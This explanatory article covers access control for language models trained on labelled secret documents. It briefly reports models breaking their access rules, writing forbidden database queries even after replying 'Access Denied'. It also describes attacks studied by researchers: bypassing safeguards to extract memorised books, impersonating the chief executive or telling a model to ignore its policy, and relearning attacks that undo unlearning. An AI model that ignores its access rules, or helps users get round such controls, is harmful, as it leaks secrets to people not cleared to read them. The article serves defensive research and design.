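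An answer could have a lower label than the model if it could be traced to particular training documents, but Wutschitz and colleagues explain why this is difficult. They define a source as any part of the data that would have produced the same answer by itself. For a model fine-tuned on the whole collection, the only source anyone can identify with certainty is the whole collection. Every answer therefore gets the model's full label, so labelling answers separately has no benefit.

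The US claims also allow an answer to carry only some of its sources' permissions, and let the user confirm the permissions before the software decides whether to remove any. If the remaining permissions admit people who could not read all the sources, removing the others is declassification, which the user can't authorise alone in a mandatory scheme. It is also unsafe to lower a label just because an answer looks harmless. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, an attacker gets an assistant to suggest a meeting on 7 May, which reveals that a project's revenue is $7 million.

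A US patent examiner rejected Palantir's claims in February 2026 as obvious combinations of earlier inventions. The rejection did not address whether the idea works. It was "final", but that ends only one round of examination, and Palantir's representatives discussed the case with the examiner in May. By the end of that month, Prosecution Insights listed no grant.

### Lowering a model's label

An organisation can also declassify the training data, the model or a single answer. Before training, an official can remove the secret passages from a memo and lower its label, which may lower the model's label too. Reviewing a single answer is also manageable, because the answer is short and the software can list the documents it used.

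The trained model is the hardest to review. Wutschitz and colleagues point out that giving it to anyone who isn't allowed to read all its training data amounts to declassifying that data. A reviewer can ask the model test questions but may miss a leak.

They suggest that an organisation could base the decision on differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one contributor's data can affect the model. The organisation would first have to agree on how much leakage to accept. The method gives weaker protection to information that several people have contributed, such as the Lindau closure, which a dozen managers may have written e-mails about.

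A model's label can sometimes fall without retraining. Once the company announces the closure, an official can make the plan Public. If the plan was the only Secret document in the assistant's training data, the join drops to (Confidential, {A}), and Maria can use the assistant. If an official instead raises a document's label after training, some people have to lose access to the model. Updating the model's label in either case requires a record of which documents the engineers used.

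## Why is it hard to separate what a model has learned from mixed data?

An organisation that keeps a record of the training documents knows what went into a model. But it still can't check permissions document by document, because training spreads what the model learns from each document across the weights.

### What one document does to the weights

For each small batch of training text, the software calculates how the model's prediction error would change if each weight were slightly higher. It then adjusts all the weights at once:

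new weights = old weights − η × g,

where g lists those rates of change, one for each weight, and η is a small number that keeps the step short. The finished weights are the starting weights plus the sum of many thousands of such steps. Ahmadi, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Too Smart for Their Own Good?*, a paper from a US defence contractor, say that a single document touches millions or even billions of weights, in a way that would be very difficult or impossible to trace and undo.

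Saving the training step that the closure plan caused and subtracting it later would not remove all of the plan's influence. The software calculates each step from the current weights, so every later step would have been slightly different without the plan. Setting the weights that help answer questions about Lindau to zero would also harm answers about the other factories, which Maria is allowed to ask about, if the same weights help with both.

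### How much text models memorise

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model could sometimes continue a passage from its training data word for word when given the beginning. Two years later Nasr and colleagues used a simple repetitive prompt to get real names and e-mail addresses out of ChatGPT. In what is now the standard test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data, and count the passage as memorised if the model produces the next 50 exactly.

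Some models can reproduce much more than that. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. They first had to bypass the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. They tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10%.

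A model may have memorized a text even if it doesn't recite it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to write out scenes from 81 books, given only plot summaries. It never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and two other models on novels by Haruki Murakami, and the models began to reproduce books by more than 30 other authors, in some cases 85–90% of the text. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect, which suggests that training on the Murakami novels led the models to reproduce text they had memorized during their original training.

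Those percentages come from a lenient measure, because Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers per scene and counted any run of at least five matching words. In the tests on other authors, about three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of fewer than ten. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which can't be chance.

Famous books appear in training data many times, unlike an organisation's memos. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They fine-tuned small open models on a single pass through a million short passages, leaving out any that the model could already complete. One model memorised 0.015% of passages from ordinary web pages but 4.6% of those from the internal e-mails of Enron, the failed energy company. Office e-mail is full of forwarded text and standard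 wording, and models are more likely to memorise passages that share wording with the rest of the collection.

Larger models memorise more. Borkar and colleagues studied one family of models, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and found that doubling a model's size raised its memorisation rate by about 30% to 80%, depending on the data.

They also built a program that predicts, before any fine-tuning, which passages a model will memorise. Removing the riskiest 10% of passages cut memorisation by about half for computer code and almost to zero for web pages, with little effect on the model's general ability. An organisation could use the program's ranking to decide which passages a person should check first. The ranking works less well for text that resembles conversation. The riskiest 1% contained over 90% of the memorised web passages but less than 10% of the memorised passages from chatbot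 conversations.

Tests of memorisation can overstate or understate what a model has memorised. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens. It did so for 7.5% of the passages in its training data, but also for 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore good guessing. Longer passages are much harder to guess, so they are better evidence of memorisation.

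Cooper and colleagues calculated, for whole books, the exact probability that Llama 3.1 70B would produce a given passage. In one case a probability of 10⁻²⁷ was enough to show memorisation, because comparable text the model hadn't seen was even less likely. Nobody could find such a passage by asking the model questions, however many they asked. A model may therefore have learned secrets even if it reveals none when a reviewer questions it.

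### Working out what no document states

Suppose the engineers retrain division A's assistant without any Secret documents. The remaining Confidential documents include a cleaning contract for the Lindau factory that ends in March, a shift plan with no names after that date, and a letter moving a customer's orders to another site. None of them mentions a closure, but the assistant may still infer from them that the factory will close, and tell Maria.

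In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine evidence in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five disguised cities, such as the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney. There were about 5,000 statements for each disguised city, and every known city they mentioned was at least 2,000 km from it. They then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances. Ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also pick out a typical local food, although the training data never mentioned food.

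In another task, each training example was a single flip of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% accuracy whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model was trained on from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

GPT-3.5 did worse when it had up to 200 of the same examples in its context window and had to answer immediately. It essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. So a model can learn a pattern from fine-tuning that it would miss if it only read some of the documents. The comparison was not entirely fair, because fine-tuning used many more examples and the models could not reason step by step.

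The models often failed on more complicated patterns, and Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous from ordinary training data, which is much messier than the data they used. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both, and today's models are far more capable than either.

Later work has found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to always choose the risky option. Some of the models could then describe themselves as risky, although no training example had said so. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. If an organisation trains a model in stages, the model may therefore use a harmless Public fact from the first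 stage to explain something in a later one.

It is debatable whether the assistant's guess about Lindau counts as leakage. Maria is allowed to read all three documents and could have drawn the same conclusion. The assistant also passes the noninterference test, since it would have given the same answer if the Secret plan had never existed. But Maria would have had to notice those three documents among 6,000. An official may classify a combination like this, and Ahmadi and colleagues warn that if such decisions keep raising a model's level, the model could become useless for its intended purpose. Leaving out the Secret documents doesn't solve this, and nobody can list in advance every conclusion a model might draw from the rest.

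### Why differential privacy fits badly

Differential privacy, which Wutschitz and colleagues suggested as a basis for lowering a model's label, works by capping each record's effect on the weights and adding random noise to hide what remains. Formally, a training method M has a guarantee of ε if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

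With ε = 1, including a record can make any outcome at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. This is useful protection if only one personnel file mentions an employee's illness.

The Lindau closure is different because it might come up in 500 documents, including budgets, e-mails and minutes. Removing one document can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^ε. These factors multiply, so removing k documents can change the probability by a factor of up to e^(kε). The guarantee of ε for one document therefore weakens to kε for the group.

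With ε = 1 and 500 documents, the factor is e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷. No probability can exceed 1, so this bound allows the model to go from almost never mentioning the closure to mentioning it every time. The bound describes the worst case, so the model may not leak, but an official can't rely on the bound when deciding whether to lower a label.

The engineers could aim for a total of 1 by setting ε to 0.002 for each document, but they would have to add far more noise. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) cites work by Ginart and colleagues showing that protecting a whole set of documents on one topic in this way makes the model perform too poorly to be practical.

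Another possibility is to treat all of division A's files as one record, so that it no longer matters how often a secret recurs. The trained model must then be nearly the same with or without those files, so it can't learn much from them. Two divisions are too few for differential privacy to work well. It works best when many people each contribute a little, because the model can then learn what they have in common while hiding what is particular to each.

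### Can a model unlearn a document?

If a secret is already in the weights, an organisation can retrain the model without it or try to remove it from the existing model. Researchers call the second option unlearning. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning methods, divides them into two families. Some change the weights, for example by running training in reverse on the unwanted text so that the model predicts it worse. Others interfere with the model while it answers but leave the weights unchanged, so the knowledge may still be in them.

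Changing the weights doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge either. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest, where it recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy. A model that had lost those facts would have had to guess, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

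Deeb and Roger worked on removing facts that the model had learned in its original training. Their results suggest that facts learned in later fine-tuning are harder to recover once removed. This is somewhat encouraging for organisations, which mostly add their own documents by fine-tuning.

Maria can't carry out this attack because she can't retrain the assistant, but the engineers might do it by accident. According to Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning, so next month's routine update could restore the assistant's knowledge of the closure plan. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes many of these failures to syntax, the way sentences are built.

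Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, found that conversation alone could often recover supposedly forgotten knowledge over several turns, for instance when the user asked the model to correct itself. Stronger unlearning helped, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid instead of erasing the knowledge.

Secrets that appear in many documents are a problem for unlearning too. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) finds that most unlearning methods remove the chosen examples but not the influence of similar ones. If the engineers make the assistant unlearn the closure plan but miss forty e-mails about it, the assistant may still be able to reveal the date.

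The best recent results are considerably better. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes a few dominant patterns of activity inside a model, and that retraining easily restores these. They therefore aimed their method at the many minor patterns. They tested it against Deeb and Roger's retraining attack, using multiple-choice questions about cyber-attacks on which guessing would score about 25%.

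| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – |
| Standard method (RMU) | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Best combination | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination hardly affected the model's general knowledge. It relied on an earlier technique as well as the new one, since adding only the new one to the standard method lowered the score after retraining by less than a point. The experiment tested only one kind of attack, and the model still regained a few of the lost points.

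Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model that knew English and Korean to imitate one that had only seen English, until their outputs were almost identical. With a little further training, it still picked up Korean much faster than the English-only model did. But when they trained a new model with random weights to imitate the English-only one, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

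Starting with new weights takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to add noise to the unlearned model's weights, then repair the model by training it to imitate the version without noise. In tests, the strongest form of this method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. That could be worthwhile for a developer of large models. An organisation that has only fine-tuned a model can usually return to the original version and repeat the fine-tuning without the document, which is simpler and more certain. If the document was used only to train an adapter, the organisation can remove the adapter.

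### When labels are wrong or change

All these methods depend on knowing which text is secret. A file server also needs correct labels, but labeling mistakes there are easier to contain. If someone mislabels a Secret memo as Confidential, it leaks only to the people who open it, and an official can correct the label once someone notices. A model trained on the memo could reveal it to any of its users, and correcting the label doesn't change the model's weights.

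Even a low rate of labelling errors can put Secret documents into a training set this large. Suppose each of the 6,000 documents used to train A's Confidential model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a Secret document with the wrong label. The training data would then contain six Secret documents on average, and if the errors are independent, the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 400.

Many documents also contain information at more than one level. If a forty-page board report has one paragraph about the Lindau closure, labelling the whole report Secret keeps 39 harmless pages out of the Confidential model. The engineers could split the report and label each passage, but someone would have to judge every passage, and a passage that looks harmless may refer to the closure indirectly.

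An experiment by Ahmadi and colleagues shows how easily redaction can fail if it doesn't cover every document. They took fifteen internal documents about a piece of software, nine of which named the program used to build it, and removed the name and any obvious hints from four of the nine, which eliminated about 70% of the references. After fine-tuning on all fifteen, Llama 3 still named the program when they asked. The model didn't need to infer the name, because five documents still contained it. They asked only one model one question, but an organisation that removes sensitive information from its official reports and leaves it in its e-mails would have the same problem.

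Some documents have no label, and Lee and colleagues consider it often infeasible to label everything in a large training collection. Treating unlabelled documents as Secret is safe but may leave little to train on, while treating them as Public risks leaks. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that its design coped with partly labelled data far better than filtering did.

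A label that is correct when training starts can also be wrong a month later. The Lindau closure may have begun as a Confidential suggestion in a cost review, and an official may have made the review Secret once the board took the suggestion seriously. By then A's Confidential model has learned from the review and has 400 users. Under the join rule, the model becomes (Secret, {A}) as soon as the review does, and 350 of those users lose access until engineers have trained a replacement. Copies of the model and logged answers that draw on the review need the higher label too. If officials raise labels every week, the organisation has to retrain every week, go without the model until the next retraining, or accept that some users can ask about things they are no longer allowed to read.

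## Can one shared model answer each user according to clearance?

Under the join rule, Maria cannot use the assistant at all because some of its training documents are Secret. Her organisation could instead try to control the answers by training one assistant on everything, having the software tell it who is asking, and relying on it to give Jonas the closing date of the Lindau factory but refuse it to Maria. In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar call this ability "sensitivity awareness" and argue that simply filtering data by clearance can harm both performance and privacy.

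In the Bell-LaPadula model, such an assistant is a trusted program, exempt from the ban on writing data to a lower classification level. Engineers can read the code of an ordinary trusted program, but they can judge a language model only by testing it, so the evidence for these methods is almost entirely test results.

### Writing the rules into the prompt

The simplest method is to describe the user's permissions in the instructions that the model receives with each question. An administrator can change these instructions in a minute without retraining the model. But the rules are only text that influences the model's next word, along with the user's question and the model's training, so nothing guarantees that the answer will follow them.

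Researchers often test this on databases, where a program can work out the correct decision. The model has to translate an everyday question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. An SQL query names the tables and columns it uses, so software can compare them with the user's permissions. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes 21,502 such tests, built from 53 databases. In one example, a sales analyst who may read the sales table but not the employees' departments asks which departments sell the most per employee. A model can easily write a query that answers the question correctly but breaks the rules by reading the employees' departments.

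Many systems that had done well with unrestricted access did much worse when they had to follow access rules, especially those built on open-weight models. Fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt helped only a little. Sometimes a model followed the rules while reasoning about the request but then wrote the forbidden query anyway, which Fei and colleagues call the "refusal cliff". They want the database to keep checking every query. A forbidden query then produces only an error message, but an assistant that answers from its weights has no such check.

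### Adding a second model as a checker

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs on the same kind of task. Each of 233 databases had four roles. One could read everything, one only certain tables, one only certain columns, and one very little. In the first design, one model received the rules and either wrote a query or refused. In the second, one model wrote the query without seeing the rules, and another checked it against them. The third used a model fine-tuned on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

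The table gives their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model allows forbidden requests or refuses permitted ones. Spider and BIRD are two standard collections of databases and questions. BIRD has more complex databases and longer access rules.

| Model | Questions | Rules in prompt | With a checker | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Spider | 0.80 | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | BIRD | 0.70 | 0.85 | – |
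| Llama 3.1 8B | Spider | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BIRD | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | Spider | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | BIRD | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The checker improved every score, but GPT-4o-mini was the checker in all of those runs, so the two weaker models' scores rose partly because a stronger model made the decision. When Llama or Mistral checked GPT-4o-mini's queries on Spider instead, the score fell to about 0.67, below GPT-4o-mini's score alone. Fine-tuning worked best on Spider, where the training examples came from, and lost most of its advantage on BIRD.

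Long rules were the hardest to enforce. On BIRD, the design with a checker allowed 5.5% of forbidden requests when the rules averaged 2,700 characters, but 33% when they averaged 22,700. The fine-tuned Mistral's rate rose from 8% to 40%. Small models sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the query anyway.

An ordinary program can check SQL, and Klisura and colleagues used one to mark the tests. Prose is harder to check. To stop the sentence "The Lindau factory will close in March", a checker has to recognise that it comes from the closure plan, so it needs some description of what the plan contains, and that description is also Secret.

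The same researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess, a benchmark of office requests. Each request comes with one, three or five permissions, and the model must choose between full access, partial access and refusal. With one permission, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 0.30 on requests that deserved full access and 0.54 on those it should have refused. With five, it scored 0.55 on refusals but zero on full access, which it never correctly granted. Adding a second step to check the first answer raised these scores only to 0.62 and 0.08. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, but Klisura and colleagues note that the much stronger GPT-4.1 had also done poorly with several rules at once.

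### Training a model on the organisation chart

In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025) tried to train models to answer or refuse a question according to the asker's role. They invented organisations with 20 roles, such as a chief executive, four department managers and their teams. For each question, they set the lowest role allowed to ask it. In the training examples, that role and its manager received an answer, while subordinates, people from other branches and outsiders were refused. They trained each model on 6,000 examples.

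Some of the models only decided whether to allow a request, and others wrote the answer or refusal. The best model reached about 90% accuracy overall, but the errors were uneven.

| Model | Questions | Permitted requests allowed | Colleagues' forbidden requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT Large, decides only | Adapted from an existing collection | 95% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, decides only | Invented office questions | 98% | 75% |
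| Llama 3.1 8B, writes the answer | Invented office questions | 95% | 69% |

The models that only made decisions turned away almost every outsider, which raised their overall accuracy. They were much worse at refusing requests from colleagues like Maria, who had a real role but the wrong one. Even the best model in the table let through about one in five of these requests.

The models' performance also depended on how the software described a role. They did worst with numerical codes, in which "1" was the chief executive and "1.1" a direct subordinate. Almheiri and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble learning that "1" may read whatever "1.1" may read. A conventional program performs this check, the dominance test, without error.

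They also added requests that falsely claimed to come from the chief executive or told the model to ignore the policy. A small Llama model resisted 70% of these, and 87% after training on similar examples. The study did not cover adding or changing roles after fine-tuning. If Maria is promoted, the software can send a different role with her questions. But if her old role gains new rights, the engineers have to train the model again.

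### A secret key and a hidden signal

In that design, the software writes the user's role in plain words at the start of the request, so a user can imitate it by writing something similar further down. Two other designs use signals that are harder to imitate.

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a secret key made of ten random tokens. Fine-tuning pairs protected questions with both a full answer and a refusal, and trains the model to favour the answer if the key is present and the refusal if it is absent. Attackers use the same technique to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. The key does not decrypt or rearrange any weights, so the protected knowledge is in the model whether or not anyone uses the key.

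In tests, a version based on Llama 3 8B chose correctly between answering and refusing 99.8% of the time when the protected knowledge was medical, and 94.8% of the time when it was a set of facts about 20 invented authors. The researchers tried ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the model refused every time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible keys, so nobody will find the right one by guessing. A user is more likely to succeed by getting the model to answer without a key, as people have done with models that had supposedly unlearned something.

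A shared key is a more immediate problem. If Jonas passes his to Maria, the model can't tell them apart. Everyone with access uses the same key, so the organisation can't cancel his copy alone, and replacing the key means retraining the model. There are also only two levels of access, with the key and without it. Liu and colleagues suggest using several keys for finer control, and call for strict measures against leaks. The login software could add the key so that users never see it.

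*sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) is designed around a signal of this kind. Its two users are Alice, a trusted expert, and Bob, a member of the public. After login, a small language model rephrases every question before the main model receives it. Both users' rephrased questions may contain the 500 most common words, but the software randomly divides the rarer words into an Alice half and a Bob half. When rephrasing Bob's question, it subtracts 10 from the score of every word in Alice's half, making each about 22,000 times less likely relative to words outside that half. The result reads like normal English. The main model learns from examples to answer questions in Alice's vocabulary and to refuse sensitive ones in Bob's.

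Ordinary fine-tuning, without the signal, taught GPT-4o to refuse all of Bob's medical questions that resembled the training examples, but only 1% of his questions from a medical exam. With the signal, it refused all of Bob's questions in both sets, but it also refused Alice more often and answered only 85% of her questions from one legal collection. GPT-4.1-mini did less well, refusing 64% of Bob's exam questions.

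Saha and colleagues then tried an attack meant to get a model past its initial refusal. It worked on GPT-4o at most 0.6% of the time, compared with 12–15% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it still worked on GPT-4.1-mini 23–44% of the time. When they repeated one of the GPT-4o attacks with Alice's signal in place of Bob's, its success rate rose from 0.4% to 93.3%.

That last figure is roughly what an attacker gains by stealing Alice's password, and the researchers acknowledge that their method offers no protection in that case. But Bob gains nothing from learning how the vocabulary is divided, because the software rephrases whatever he writes. The organisation can also change Alice's password without retraining the model, an advantage over a key that the model itself has learned.

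### Adjusting the model's activations

A model's context window can also contain restricted information. A hospital's AI assistant might need a patient's whole record to answer a doctor, while an accountant using the same assistant should see only part of it. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controls what each person receives by changing the numbers inside the model while it writes the answer.

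Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 for each token. The researchers gave a model the same question and document twice, once with an instruction describing a permission level and once without, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

Δh = h(with the instruction) − h(without it).

They repeated this for many questions and levels. The activations for different roles formed separate clusters, and the shifts for related permissions pointed in similar directions. In Llama, 17 directions accounted for 80% of the variation in these shifts, but reaching 95% took 220. Most of the effect of a permission level therefore lies in a small part of the space of possible activations, called a subspace.

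PERMIT makes its changes inside such a subspace, with 32 directions at a single layer. It first measures where the current activations h lie along those directions:

z = R h,

where R is a matrix with 32 rows and 4,096 columns. It then adjusts these 32 numbers for the user's permission level k:

zₖ = Wₖ z + bₖ,

where Wₖ is a small matrix and bₖ a list of 32 numbers, both specific to that level. Finally, it adds the change back to the full set of activations:

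h′ = h + α Rᵀ(zₖ − z).

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. The researchers used 0.5 because weaker settings let more information through and stronger ones damaged the answers. Training keeps the model's own weights fixed and adjusts only R and the numbers for each level, using examples of what someone at that level should receive. For a user with a different level, the software swaps in another Wₖ and bₖ. A second version, called gated, can only shrink each of the 32 numbers. It performed slightly worse on Llama and much worse on Qwen.

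The test used about 16,000 documents from a medical system, with four roles (medical, financial, logistics and personnel staff) and four levels for each. In one example, users at the lowest level learn only that a patient had a health-related visit. The second level adds her age and symptoms, the third her name, and the highest her address and telephone number.

| Method | Answers that leaked, Llama 3.1 8B | Quality of permitted content (F1) | Answers that leaked, Qwen2.5 7B | Quality of permitted content (F1) |
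|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 96.8% | 0.85 | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| ControlNet, an earlier method that changes activations | 1.0% | 0.62 | 17.7% | 0.62 |
| PERMIT, gated version | 0.1% | 0.82 | 11.0% | 0.71 |
| PERMIT, main version | 0.0% | 0.83 | 2.5% | 0.80 |

These are good results, especially because PERMIT kept most of the permitted content. In another test on Llama, users claimed to be administrators or told the model to ignore its rules. The main version of PERMIT leaked in 1.0% of cases, compared with 14.0% for rules in the prompt.

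Sun and colleagues found no leaks in about 300 test questions at each level, but the true rate at each level could still be as high as 1%. They also counted a leak only if the answer contained text matching a forbidden field, so their test would catch a telephone number but could miss a paraphrased diagnosis. Medical records have separate fields, whereas a factory closure can come up anywhere in a memo and in any wording. When records have separate fields, the software can often remove the forbidden ones before the model sees them.

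### A version that needs no training

Several of the same researchers had published a related method in January 2026. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, shorten its name to AAAC. From a small set of labelled questions, they calculate the average activations for each permission class and call this average the class's anchor. When a question arrives, the software measures how far its activations are from the user's anchor. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In between, the software moves the activations towards the user's anchor and slightly away from those of classes the user may not access:

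change = α(c − h) − β Σ(cⱼ − h),

where c is the user's anchor, the cⱼ are the forbidden ones, and h is the current activations. The researchers set α to 0.6 and β to 0.02. Adding a department requires a new anchor and some recalibration, but no fine-tuning.

The tests of AAAC used 11,000 invented questions for five departments, which are parallel groups, unlike PERMIT's rising levels. Across three models, AAAC's violation rate was 0.5–0.9%, compared with 1.8–3.3% for rules in the prompt. Even models without department rules had a rate of only 2.5–4.7%, so most of the questions can't have been very likely to cause violations. The attacks are more informative. Impersonating another role succeeded about 9% of the time against AAAC, 29% against rules in the prompt, and 90% against the models without department rules. AAAC made answers 10–25% slower.

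Zhang and colleagues expect difficulties where departments legitimately overlap, as with a director who has rights in both divisions of Maria's organisation. They tested only single questions, so a user who collects a secret in pieces over a long conversation could succeed more often. AAAC's rates can't be compared directly with PERMIT's, because the two tests used different questions and counted leaks differently.

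### Is a small leakage rate good enough?

A file server that refuses Maria once will refuse the same request a thousand times. A model that usually refuses her may answer if she rewords the question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 9%, the approximate rate for attacks on AAAC, 20 attempts give an 85% chance. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, similar questions may fail for the same reason, but a determined user learns from each failure. The published attacks mostly came from a fixed list, so they provide little evidence about users who adapt.

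Honest users cause leaks too. If 400 people each ask one question a week that touches on Secret material, a leakage rate of 0.5% means two leaks a week, and the organisation and the person asking may both fail to notice.

Most of these researchers do not claim otherwise. Sun and colleagues say that PERMIT gives no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls, not replace them. Saha and colleagues describe sudoLLM as an additional layer of security. Adding such a layer is reasonable if the other layers already keep the most serious secrets out of the model. Suppose the engineers try to train Maria's model only on documents she may read, but six mislabelled Secret memos get in. A method that refuses most questions about closures could prevent some leaks.

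An extra layer helps most if it fails on different requests from the first. Two independent layers that each let through 1% of forbidden requests would together let through 1 in 10,000. But if both layers are language models, the same wording may get past both, and the combined rate could stay close to 1%.

These methods are better suited to need-to-know rules among people who already have the required clearance. The organisation could restrict its Secret assistant to staff cleared for (Secret, {A}) and have it withhold personnel details from staff who don't need them for their work. A failure would still matter, but the details would reach only someone the organisation had already cleared for Secret information. If the organisation gave Maria access to this assistant, she could learn about Lindau from a single failure.

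## Does a separate model or adapter for each group keep data apart?

A shared assistant trained on the closure plan has to withhold it every time Maria asks. If each group's data has its own weights, the software can answer her using only weights that were not trained on the plan, so there is no need to rely on the model to withhold it.

Training a full model for each level, as in Palantir's application, would keep the data apart, but an organisation with many groups would have to store and run many large models. Most researchers therefore keep one shared model and give each group an adapter.

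### One adapter per security domain

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines a security domain as a set of records that all require the same credentials. In Maria's organisation, the documents labelled (Secret, {A}) form one domain, and those labelled (Confidential, {A}) form another.

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model repeatedly multiplies lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W₀, unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones, A and B. For an input x, the output becomes

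y = W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If A has eight rows and B has eight columns, together they contain only 65,536. Training changes A and B but not W₀, so turning the adapter off removes the term BAx and restores the original model.

Suppose the engineers train one adapter on A's Confidential documents and another on A's Secret ones, including the closure plan. When Maria asks a question, the software loads only the first adapter. The plan had no effect on any of the weights used to answer her, so she can't extract it by rewording her question.

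Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, use the same noninterference test as Wutschitz and colleagues. If *a* is the set of domains a user may read, and the training collections D and D′ differ only in other domains, then for every question x,

M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x),

where M gives the probability of each possible answer. Differential privacy allows a small difference between the two sides, but this test allows none.

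### What the guarantee depends on

The labels have to be right, as they do for a shared model. But a labelling mistake is easier to fix, because the engineers have to retrain only the adapters that learned from the mislabelled document.

The system also has to identify each user. Jayaraman and colleagues assume that it authenticates users, looks up their permitted domains and attaches this list to every question, and that users can neither see nor change the list. Maria therefore can't change which adapter the software loads by writing that she is the chief executive, but she can by logging in with Jonas's stolen password.

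Finally, the base model must be trained only on data that every group may see, because every group uses it. If the engineers build their adapters on a model that a colleague has already fine-tuned on the whole archive, separating the adapters won't keep the groups' data apart.

Even if all this is in order, the Confidential adapter may infer the closure from the cleaning contract and the shift plan, which Maria is allowed to read.

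### Choosing an adapter can leak information

A user may have access to dozens of domains, and running all their adapters for every question would be slow and make the answers worse. The system therefore needs a router, a component that picks the most relevant adapters. Developers usually train the router on all the data. Tiwari and colleagues point out that this breaks the guarantee, even if the router only ever picks adapters the user may use.

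Suppose a router has learned from the closure plan that questions about Lindau are related to redundancies. When Maria asks how many people work there, the router picks an adapter trained on the company's redundancy guidelines, which she is allowed to read. The answer comes only from weights she is permitted to use, but it mentions notice periods and severance pay, which strongly hints at the closure.

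Tiwari and colleagues' design chooses adapters without using any information from forbidden domains. An existing language model, BERT, turns a sample of each domain's text into a list of 768 numbers. The software does the same with the beginning of the user's text, compares the result with the lists for the permitted domains only, and picks the three best matches, with some preference for domains that have more training data. It then weights the three adapters' predictions by how well each has predicted the text so far.

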